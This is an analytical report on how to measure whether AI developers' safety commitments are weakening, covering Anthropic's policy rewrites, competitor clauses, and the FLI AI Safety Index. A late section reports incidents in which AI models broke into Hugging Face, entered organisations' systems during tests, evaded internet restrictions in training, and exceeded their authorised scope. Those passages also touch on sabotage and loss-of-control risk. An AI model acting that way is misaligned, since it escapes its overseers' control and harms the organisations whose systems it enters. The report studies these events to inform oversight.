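Neither promise applies in a close race with one careless competitor, or when Anthropic cannot tell what its competitors are doing. Williams and Freund, of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London, describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others fell short, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

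Version 3.0 also turned a future requirement to protect model weights from theft by states into a recommendation for the whole industry. That protection is roughly level 4 on the five-level scale of the research organisation RAND. Version 3.0 also dropped the threshold for a model that could do all the work of a junior Anthropic researcher. The old policy had required a written case, once a model reached that threshold, that the company had reduced the risks of misaligned behaviour to an acceptable level.

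In return, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a system card, the report must assess the overall level of risk and explain why the benefits justify it. It also covers internal models if they pose significant extra risks. If Anthropic proceeds largely because its competitors' models are already dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also has a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it calls ambitious but does not treat as binding.

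### The reasons for the rewrite

Anthropic gave three main reasons: capability thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had done little to regulate AI, and some of the stronger safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. On the first point, even a long laboratory trial in biology gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies end.

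Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds that the old rules gave staff a reason to underestimate danger. Declaring that a model had crossed the next threshold could have forced Anthropic to pause, perhaps for years, while it built defences against state-backed thieves. He expects reports to be more candid without such automatic consequences. He also denies that the company made the change because its current models had become highly dangerous.

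Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put more weight on competition. He told TIME, in remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone" and that promises to act alone made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He denied that the change was a U-turn.

Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to change how Anthropic measures capability, and distorted incentives are a good reason to separate the risk assessment from the decision to pause. Neither shows that the models are less dangerous than Anthropic had thought. Nor does competition, but it explains why the company might now tolerate a risk it had promised not to take.

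### Coding version 3.0 clause by clause

| Part of version 3.0 | Direction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Promise to pause now depends on competitors | Looser | Lowered standard |
| Protection against theft by states becomes a recommendation | Looser | Lowered standard |
| "Strong arguments" replace fixed lists of future safeguards | Vaguer | Cannot be determined |
| Threshold for automating junior researchers dropped | Looser | Cannot be determined |
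| Radiological and nuclear weapons removed | Looser | Cannot be determined |
| Sabotage by AI models added | Stricter | New risk covered |
| Existing safeguards against biological and chemical misuse | Unchanged | None needed |
| Risk Reports and outside review | Stricter | New duties |

Anthropic's introduction to version 3.0 largely settles the first row. It explains that the old policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The company no longer makes that promise. In the notation above, r* used to limit the risk from Anthropic's own models, and Anthropic can now exceed that limit when competitors are careless.

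Anthropic now requires less protection of itself under some conditions, so its own standard is lower, even if the change was justified. Anthropic could defend the change by saying that it has reassessed a different quantity, the total risk from all developers, and concluded that this risk would rise if it alone paused. That may be true, and it may make the new policy wiser than the old one.

The security row has the same explanation. Anthropic argues that the strongest protection on RAND's scale, level 5, is not currently possible. This is a good reason to doubt that the company could have kept a promise of such protection, but it is not evidence that theft has become less dangerous.

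Anthropic's removal of the threshold for automating junior researchers is harder to judge. On 10 February 2026, the company announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming harder. It removed the threshold two weeks later. The timing is suspicious, but Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and the new Risk Reports continue to cover sabotage. So the company may have replaced a formal duty with similar work, though it no longer has to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

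Anthropic staff could read early discussion of a similar redesign in January 2025, according to Drake Thomas, an employee quoted by Mowshowitz, so the rewrite as a whole was not a hurried response to one release. Karnofsky received private feedback on drafts, but the decision was up to Anthropic's board, in consultation with the Trust.

Risk Reports only partly replace the pause commitment, because they can reveal a danger without stopping a release. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. Anthropic must get outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But they receive the report up to a week after the board does and have 30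 days to comment, so their criticism may come after the decision.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but later became more positive. They still think that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they already doubted that the company would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it would not keep. They also point out that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it believes no company can solve the problem alone.

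Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change openly instead of breaking the promise later. His main complaint is that people relied on the promise. He cites a conversation in which Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger told a critic that the conditions for pausing were very clear, and he reports that other employees called the policy binding. Hubinger has since replied that he meant only that the policy stated clear conditions, not that Anthropic could never change them. This dispute affects how much to trust the company's new promises, but not whether the old text was stricter.

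Mowshowitz also predicts that Anthropic will invest less in safeguards now that missing a target no longer forces it to stop. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the Roadmap's goals, including the launch of ambitious security research projects. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met another on 6 October, almost three months early. For that goal, it built an automated system to find ways around its filters on biological weapons and compared the results with those of outsiders it pays to find such flaws. These early results are some evidence against the prediction, but Anthropic chose goals it thought it could reach and judged for itself whether it had.

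### Changes after version 3.0

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The changelog in version 3.4, published that month, includes some changes that tightened the policy and others that loosened it.

| Version | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (April) | Anthropic may pause in situations the policy does not list | Clearer |
| 3.1 (April) | The AI research threshold refers to overall progress, not researchers' productivity | Clearer; looser on one reading |
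| 3.2 (April) | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
| 3.3 (May) | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Uncertain |
| 3.4 (July) | AI can speed up research greatly without crossing the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | Clearer; looser on one reading |
| 3.4 (July) | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser |
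| 3.4 (July) | Anthropic must disclose that it has redacted a public report | Stricter |

The edits to the AI research threshold may matter most, because that threshold defines the "highly capable" models that can trigger compulsory outside review and the promises to delay. Anthropic acknowledges that version 3.0 could be read as meaning a doubling of researchers' productivity. On that reading, its employees' guess of a twelvefold gain would have put the company far past the threshold, whereas METR's estimate of overall progress put it almost exactly at it. Anthropic says it was clarifying what it had always meant, which is plausible, but the clarification also delayed when the strictest rules apply. We cannot tell from the text why Anthropic made the change.

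In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even when no rule requires a pause. In November 2026 it did something close to this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its next one by six weeks. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called the training delay proactive and said no specific safety risk had caused it. The company also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on future ones.

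A coder should record these steps as a tightening in practice and leave the verdict on the February text unchanged. The steps are also evidence against the view that Anthropic would never slow down alone. In April, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. Amodei described the delays as costly, though people may disagree about whether six weeks is an extended period.

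### The May 2025 change on insider threats

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply to its most capable model. The old standard excluded from its scope only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for or under pressure from a state. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under the narrower standard.

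Anthropic presented the change as a correction to its view of the threat. Its main concern was that many people might get access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that the few employees able to steal the model added little risk.

This argument leaves out the possibility that one thief could publish the model's weights and give large numbers of people that access. A few employees can also pose a substantial risk. If 20 people could steal the weights, and each independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of a theft that year would be about 2%. Anthropic may have had good reasons to think the chance was much lower, but it gave no estimate.

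The timing also counts against the company. If a developer releases four major models a year and is equally likely to revise its policy on any day, about 9% of revisions will fall within the eight days before a release (4 × 8 / 365). Anthropic had also published a revision six weeks earlier, on 31 March, without this change. But staff may have examined the standard closely because they were preparing to meet it.

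The answers to the other questions are mixed. The March revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, so Anthropic both tightened and loosened its policy that spring. But the company named no substitute for the protection it removed in May and mentioned no outside review. The requirement became looser, and the evidence leans towards a lowered standard. Anthropic's reason for the change cannot be determined without its estimates of the risk from insiders or records of whether it could have met the old rule.

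### OpenAI's April 2025 framework

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, made two changes that are hard to classify for different reasons. It removed persuasion from the list of risks that OpenAI tracks and allowed the company to adjust its safeguards in response to a competitor.

When OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, it removed a threshold that could have held back a release. Whether this reduced protection depends on what else OpenAI does about the danger. For example, it could punish users who break its rules against political manipulation, but those rules would not stop it from releasing an exceptionally persuasive model. A coder would need to compare the rules with the old threshold and look for evidence that persuasion had become less dangerous. Until then, the coder would record the framework's direction as "looser" and the reason as "cannot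 be determined".

The competitor clause is more clearly a lowering of the standard, though a conditional one. GovAI's study *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found no such clause in OpenAI's first framework. The second framework lets OpenAI require less of itself if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would limit how much its own safeguards could reduce the overall risk. That argument does not depend on OpenAI's models being less dangerous.

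The clause's conditions meaningfully limit its use. For example, OpenAI has to rigorously confirm what the competitor has done and share information showing that its own safeguards remain more protective. No safeguard changes until OpenAI uses the clause, so the coder should record the clause when it appears and make a second entry if OpenAI uses it.

### Judging risk against competitors

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks, and at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what competitors' models already pose. Williams and colleagues describe how the wording developed.

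| Company | First framework | Latest framework in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Exception only in an extreme emergency | Can lower safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | No such clause | Can adjust safeguards if a competitor lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | No such clause | Can adjust security if similar public models have weaker security |
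| Meta | The worst threshold applies only if the harm could not occur without "this particular model" | Same |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models | Same |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to publicly available research and tools | Same |

The argument for these clauses is that stronger safeguards on one model may prevent very little if a terrorist can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards. Stronger safeguards can also slow down the company that adopts them.

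Williams and colleagues reply that a company would struggle to establish that this situation exists. It would have to judge a competitor's capabilities and safeguards from outside, when Anthropic was unsure whether even its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a threshold. Commercial pressure could also lead the company to overrate its own safeguards or underrate the competitor's.

Even an accurate comparison might not justify lowering safeguards, because people don't always switch to the least protected model. Suppose 1,000 people seek help with a weapon, half from each of two equally capable models. One model blocks 98% of attempts and the other 90%, so 10 + 50 = 60 attempts succeed. If the first model's developer lowers its protection to match the second, 50 + 50 = 100 succeed, an increase of two-thirds. The first model's safeguards would make no difference only if everyone already used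 the less protected model. Some attackers might also combine two models with different strengths.

Other dangers grow with each additional unsafe model. More people receive harmful medical advice if more chatbots give it. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is about 2%. The argument for matching a careless competitor is therefore strongest for misuse by well-informed attackers and much weaker for accidents or loss of control.

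The clauses could lower standards even if every company assessed its competitors perfectly. One careless developer could trigger similar cuts at several others. Standards could also erode through small steps. If each adjustment raises the total risk by 10%, which a company might regard as small, eight adjustments more than double it (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). TIME, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reported a similar concern about version 3.0 from Chris Painter of METR. He warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow slowly and never set off an alarm.

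OpenAI's requirement to remain more protective than its competitor would stop its safeguards from falling to the competitor's level, but they could come close. If OpenAI blocked 99% of attacks and a competitor blocked 90%, OpenAI could fall to 91% and still comply, although nine times as many attacks would get through. OpenAI's promise not to meaningfully increase the overall risk might rule this out, depending on what it considers meaningful. A company could prevent gradual erosion by limiting the total increase in risk since a fixed date.

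Anthropic makes a broader argument than OpenAI. In version 3.0, it warns that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and those that pause will lose the ability to do useful safety research. Karnofsky adds that some companies close behind would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that by pausing Anthropic might look alarmist rather than persuade governments to act.

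Whether this is right depends on how much a leading company reduces the danger from others. Suppose competitors alone create a 3% yearly risk of catastrophe, and Anthropic's models would add 1 percentage point. Continuing would lower the total risk only if Anthropic's research and influence cut the competitors' risk by more than a third, to below 2%. No published measurement shows whether the effect is that large.

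The argument also applies better to pauses than to other safeguards. A filter against dangerous biological questions can protect people without making a company fall far behind, and Anthropic has kept its existing filters. Not everyone accepts that a precaution is pointless if others would cause the harm anyway. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Some courts would hold every mine owner responsible, even though no single owner could have prevented the disease.

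Amodei now emphasizes developers' own choices more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Anthropic's six-week delay that month allows a limited test of the claim that restraint by one company achieves little. An analyst can record whether competitors used the time to release models sooner, kept to their plans, or adopted similar delays.

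Each time a company uses a competitor clause, the record should include what the competitor did, when, and which safeguard the company then lowered. Anthropic's policy should make this easier, because it requires any Risk Report that relies on marginal risk in a high-risk industry to compare the company's models and safeguards with those of its competitors. A record of a company lowering a safeguard after a competitor did would be direct evidence of a race to the bottom, even if the company correctly judged that it contributed little to the risk.

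## Combining the indicators and testing for a trend

In the same year, a developer can weaken a promise, improve its filters and publish less about both. An analyst can report these changes side by side or combine them into one number, called a composite score. A composite score makes it easy to rank companies and draw a trend line, but it can hide changes that offset each other, as the OECD's environmental index can.

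Combining indicators works best when they measure nearly the same thing, as five tests of one filter do. It works badly for a pause commitment and the strength of a filter, because nobody knows how much stronger a filter must be to make up for a dropped commitment. If every indicator falls, the analyst can report a fall without choosing weights. If some rise and others fall, the result depends on the weights, so the analyst should report the indicators separately.

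### How the AI Safety Index works

The best-known composite is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. The institute collects evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Independent reviewers (seven in the July 2026 edition) then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The institute converts the grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

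Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, but reviewers can weight the indicators within a domain as they like. This lets an expert ignore a trivial indicator, but the choice of weights can also reverse a trend. Suppose Birch, an invented company, makes its framework clearer but weakens its pause commitment. Its mark for clarity rises from 2 to 3, and its mark for the commitment falls from 3 to 1. A reviewer who weights the two equally lowers Birch's grade from 2.5 to 2. One who gives clarity three-quarters of the weight raises it from 2.25 to 2.5.

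Something similar may have happened with Anthropic. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- between December 2025 and July 2026, and it dropped its pause commitment in the same period. One reviewer wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate what grade other weights would have produced.

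### Scores across four editions

The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), covered six companies. Three more editions have followed. On 2 December 2026, the institute's home page still listed the July edition as current.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
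| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | | | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | | | | 0.33 |
| Average of all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the original six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average score for all companies fell by 0.28 between the last two editions. Part of the drop occurred because the July 2026 edition added Mistral, a French developer that came last. Without Mistral, the July average is 1.39 instead of 1.27. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell by 0.16, and adding Mistral accounts for the other 0.12, or about 40% of the total drop.

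Even the smaller fall describes few of the eight companies well. xAI and DeepSeek account for more than 80% of it, while the other six fell by an average of only 0.04. Letter grades can also exaggerate small changes. OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03, just enough to cross the boundary at 2.3. (The July report's text still gives OpenAI a C+, but its table gives a C.)

The domains moved in different directions. The next table counts how many of the eight companies' letter grades changed between December 2025 and July 2026.

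| Domain | Rose | Unchanged | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Current harms | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Existential safety | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Governance and accountability | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Information sharing | 2 | 0 | 6 |

Anthropic's overall score moved by only 0.01, although its grades rose in four domains and fell in the other two. xAI and DeepSeek are easier to judge because neither company's grade rose in any domain, so their overall scores would fall under almost any set of weights.

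Single indicators can be more informative than the total or domain grades. One example is whether companies run human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a dangerous task. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute assessed seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such trials on biological risk. A year later, it assessed nine companies and found none for any of their flagship models. This suggests that companies did less of one important kind of testing, though a developer might argue that results from an older model still apply.

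### Changes in the indicators and the panel

The July 2026 edition kept all 35 indicators from December and added two, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI. The 2024 edition had also covered military use. Both new indicators are in the current harms domain, where more companies' grades rose than fell, so they probably don't explain the overall decline. Without them, though, grades there might have risen more.

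The panel also changed: Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were on the December panel of eight but not the July panel, and Robert Trager joined. If the two who left had graded half a point higher than their colleagues, and Trager graded like the rest, every company's score would have fallen by 0.125 without any change in its behaviour. That is about three-quarters of the measured fall of 0.16. A harsher panel can't be the whole explanation, because it would have lowered all the scores by similar amounts, and Meta's rose by 0.22.

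The institute could check this without revealing anyone's grades by publishing separate averages for the six reviewers who served on both panels. It could also ask the current panel to grade the December evidence. Reviewers are supposed to use an absolute scale, but the July grading sheets described new state laws in California, New York and Illinois, which may have raised the reviewers' expectations.

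DeepSeek's scores suggest that the noise is large. They rose from 0.37 to 1.02 and then fell to 0.47, all within a year. The rise came when the Future of Life Institute began giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation, to help them interpret the practices of companies that publish little about their policies. But reviewers still had that summary when the score fell.

### Missing answers and the incentive to improve what counts

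DeepSeek's fall was partly due to governance, where its grade dropped from D to F. Reviewers had little evidence on the weaker companies and disagreed about how to interpret it. Some found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

How an analyst treats missing data can reverse a trend. Suppose a company, Birch, is scored from 0 to 4 on each of ten indicators. In year 1, six scores are public and average 3, and four are unknown. In year 2, Birch reveals two of the four, each of which earns 1 point, and nothing else changes. Birch's average falls from 3 to 2.5 if the analyst leaves out the unknowns, but rises from 1.8 to 2 if the analyst counts them as 0.

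| Treatment of missing indicators | Year 1 | Year 2 | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | 1.8 | 2.0 | Rise |
| Leave them out | 3.0 | 2.5 | Fall |
| Report the lowest and highest possible scores | 1.8 to 3.4 | 2.0 to 2.8 | Cannot be determined |

The range is the best choice here, because the company became more open but no safer or less safe.

Survey responses raise the same problem. In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI gave substantive answers, and companies that did not engage lost one grade step in transparency. Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, but the second group included Meta instead of xAI. Answering the survey is still one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so not answering may have contributed to xAI's fall from C to D in that domain.

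Rewarding disclosure encourages companies to disclose more, as the institute intends. In its two-page summary of the July 2026 edition, the institute says the index is meant to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards" (Future of Life Institute). Its chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. But this pressure can lead companies to improve only what reviewers can easily see. In July 2025 the institute suggested ways to raise scores "with relatively modest effort", including publishing a whistleblowing policy. By July 2026 Anthropic had joined OpenAI in publishing one. Reviewers welcomed these policies but found that even the leading companies scored at or near zero on standards for investigating complaints, and that OpenAI's record didn't match its policy.

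An analyst can watch for gaming by also tracking measures that don't affect the score. If published policies improve while complaints still go uninvestigated, the companies may be trying mainly to raise their scores. Changing the scored indicators often would make gaming harder but would also make editions harder to compare. A reasonable compromise is to keep a stable core of indicators and report a few rotating ones separately.

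### Objections to the panel and to the treatment of open models

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. The panel members' public statements support this. In a comment published with the July edition and quoted by the Future of Life Institute, David Krueger called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

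The institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and concedes that their backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments. A consistently strict panel will give low scores but can still measure a trend. But the trend is misleading if reviewers grow more worried over time and grade the same conduct more harshly. Adding reviewers with different views and publishing the spread of grades would help outsiders judge how much the grades depend on the panel.

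Mistral objects that the index penalises open models such as its own. It told Axios that its business customers decide how to fine-tune and deploy its models, and can add the controls they need. It also argued that independently scrutinised open models prevent a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an Agence France-Presse story, quotes Tegmark as saying that the institute contacted Mistral "many, many times", but the company did not answer the survey. The lack of a response could explain some of the missing evidence, but it does not show whether the indicators suit open models.

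Mistral's objection has some merit. One indicator measures whether a developer prevents users from removing safeguards by fine-tuning, which is far harder once users have the weights. The 2024 panel criticised Meta's release of model weights for this reason. Whether the low marks are unfair depends on whether the index should measure the danger from a model or the effort of its developer. A customer's good controls protect only its own users, because a criminal can download the same model without adding any.

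However, the treatment of open models can't explain most of Mistral's score. If its grade for current harms rose from F to C, its total would increase from 0.33 to at most 0.66, which is still an F. Mistral also received an F for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance, although a company with open models can still test for dangerous abilities, publish a framework and protect whistleblowers.

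### What a statistical test can do with eight companies

With so few companies, the most useful method is a matched comparison of each company with itself at an earlier date, which prevents changes in the mix of companies from looking like a trend. A sign test then counts how many companies improved and how many declined, and calculates how often chance alone would produce a split at least that lopsided.

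Of the eight companies in the last two editions, seven scored lower in the later one and one scored higher. If each were equally likely to move either way, at least seven would move in the same direction 7% of the time (2 × (8 + 1) / 2⁸), which is above the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The direction of the trend also reverses if an earlier baseline is used.

| Baseline | Companies | Average at baseline | Average in July 2026 | Rose / fell | Probability by chance |
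|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 1.25 | 1.63 | 4 / 2 | 69% |
| July 2025 | 7 | 1.40 | 1.47 | 6 / 1 | 12.5% |
| December 2025 | 8 | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1 / 7 | 7% |

Reporting only the last row would show a decline, while reporting only the second would show an improvement. December 2025 is also the baseline most likely to produce a fall, because that edition had the highest average.

A sign test ignores the size of each change, so Anthropic's fall of 0.01 counts as much as DeepSeek's fall of 0.55. If the analyst had decided beforehand to treat changes smaller than 0.05 as ties, Anthropic and OpenAI would drop out. Five of the remaining six changes were falls, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 22% of the time. A permutation test takes size into account. It keeps the sizes of all eight changes, tries all 256 combinations of plus and minus signs, and counts how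 often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. This happens in 34 combinations, or 13%.

All these tests treat the companies as independent, but the same reviewers grade all of them, so one strict new reviewer could lower every score at once. The companies are also most of the industry's leaders, not a random sample of it. An analyst can say that these eight scores fell on average without a test, which helps only in judging whether noise in the grading could have produced the fall.

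A weak result also doesn't show that standards held steady. The next table shows how often a sign test would detect a decline if each company's standards had an 80% chance of falling.

| Companies | Number that must fall to pass the 5% cut-off | Chance of detecting the decline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Impossible | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 17% |
| 12 | 10 | 56% |

Adding editions only slowly makes it easier to tell a trend from chance. If every order of scores were equally likely, the chance that an average would steadily rise or steadily fall across four editions would be 2 in 24, or 8%. Across five editions, it would be 2 in 120, or under 2%. The changes in indicators and reviewers would still need to be small for the averages to be comparable.

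Testing many indicators increases the risk of finding a trend where none exists. If ten independent indicators have no real trend, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). An analyst should therefore publish a plan before seeing the data. The plan should name one main measure and one baseline, and specify how to treat ties and missing values, which test to use, and how large a fall would matter. The analyst can use other measures and baselines as checks, but should report all the results.

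### When promises and behaviour point in different directions

The July 2026 index says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. It also notes that recent calls for a pause by company leaders depended on many rivals stopping at the same time. Within three months, OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused some work on their own. The index covers evidence only up to 3 June, so its scores do not reflect these decisions.

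| Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest planned run until 28 August | Its models broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk training environments and outside cybersecurity tests for several weeks | Its models entered three organisations' systems during tests |
| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools in September | A model in training got around internet restrictions |
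| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |

OpenAI's own *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the details of its August pause, and Anthropic described its pause in the August post that also announced its staff moves. The Press Trust of India reported the September pause and its trigger, while the Associated Press linked that pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's models probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the shelved release.

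The first three decisions look mainly like reactions to failures. They are still evidence of restraint, because the companies could have fixed the problems while training continued. But they would show that a standard held only if a rule calling for the pause had existed before the failure. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident it had additional safeguards, which leaves the decision to its own judgment.

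The shelved release is stronger evidence of a working standard, because tests found the problem before the public got the model. But OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to hold it back, since customers have little use for a model that goes beyond its instructions. The case would be clearer if OpenAI published the requirement the model failed and when it adopted that requirement.

Counting pauses would also give a misleading trend. Suppose Birch has two serious failures in one year and pauses after both, then has ten the next year and pauses after six. The number of pauses triples, but the share of failures that lead to a pause falls from 100% to 60%. More capable models can cause more failures, so an unchanged standard should produce more pauses. An analyst therefore needs to record failures that did not lead to a pause, though companies have less reason to announce these failures.

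Scoring the weaker promises −1 and the pauses +1 in a single series would give a total of zero and hide both changes. The promises should therefore count in the series for written commitments, and the pauses in the series for practice. If the companies later write these pauses into their frameworks as general rules, the series for written commitments should rise at that point.

### Why a fall would not show that competition caused it

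Even a clear fall on a well-built index could have any of several causes. Suppose two developers reach the same capability threshold in the same year, and both relax their rules because they can't afford the safeguards it requires. Their standards would fall together even if neither was reacting to the other. A change of government, pressure from investors or a shared belief that an old rule was badly designed could have the same effect.

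The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers saw clauses that depend on competitors' behaviour as an incentive for a "race to the bottom". Such a clause shows how a race could happen, but a company may never use it. Researchers could use the test for strategic interaction from environmental research to check whether companies actually react to each other, but there are too few developers and too few years of data for a reliable estimate.

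A sudden outside event can sometimes help separate the effect of competition from other causes. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models on national security grounds, then lifted the ban on 30 June, as NDTV reported. For a few weeks, Anthropic's rivals faced less competition for a reason unrelated to their own safety policies. If competition was holding standards down, those rivals might have used the time for longer tests. But few policies change that quickly, and the ban also gave other developers reason to fear that the government might restrict them next. Any change in their behaviour could have come from that fear as easily as from weaker competition.

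A better approach would be for an analyst to first predict which companies should loosen their standards most. If competition is the cause, developers with close rivals should loosen more than those with a clear lead or a protected market, and they should do so after a rival gains ground. The analyst could then check dated policy changes against internal documents or statements by the people who made them. For example, Anthropic's leaders cited competitors when explaining why the company dropped its pause commitment. That is direct evidence that competition influenced one decision, and would be even if the industry's average score had risen.
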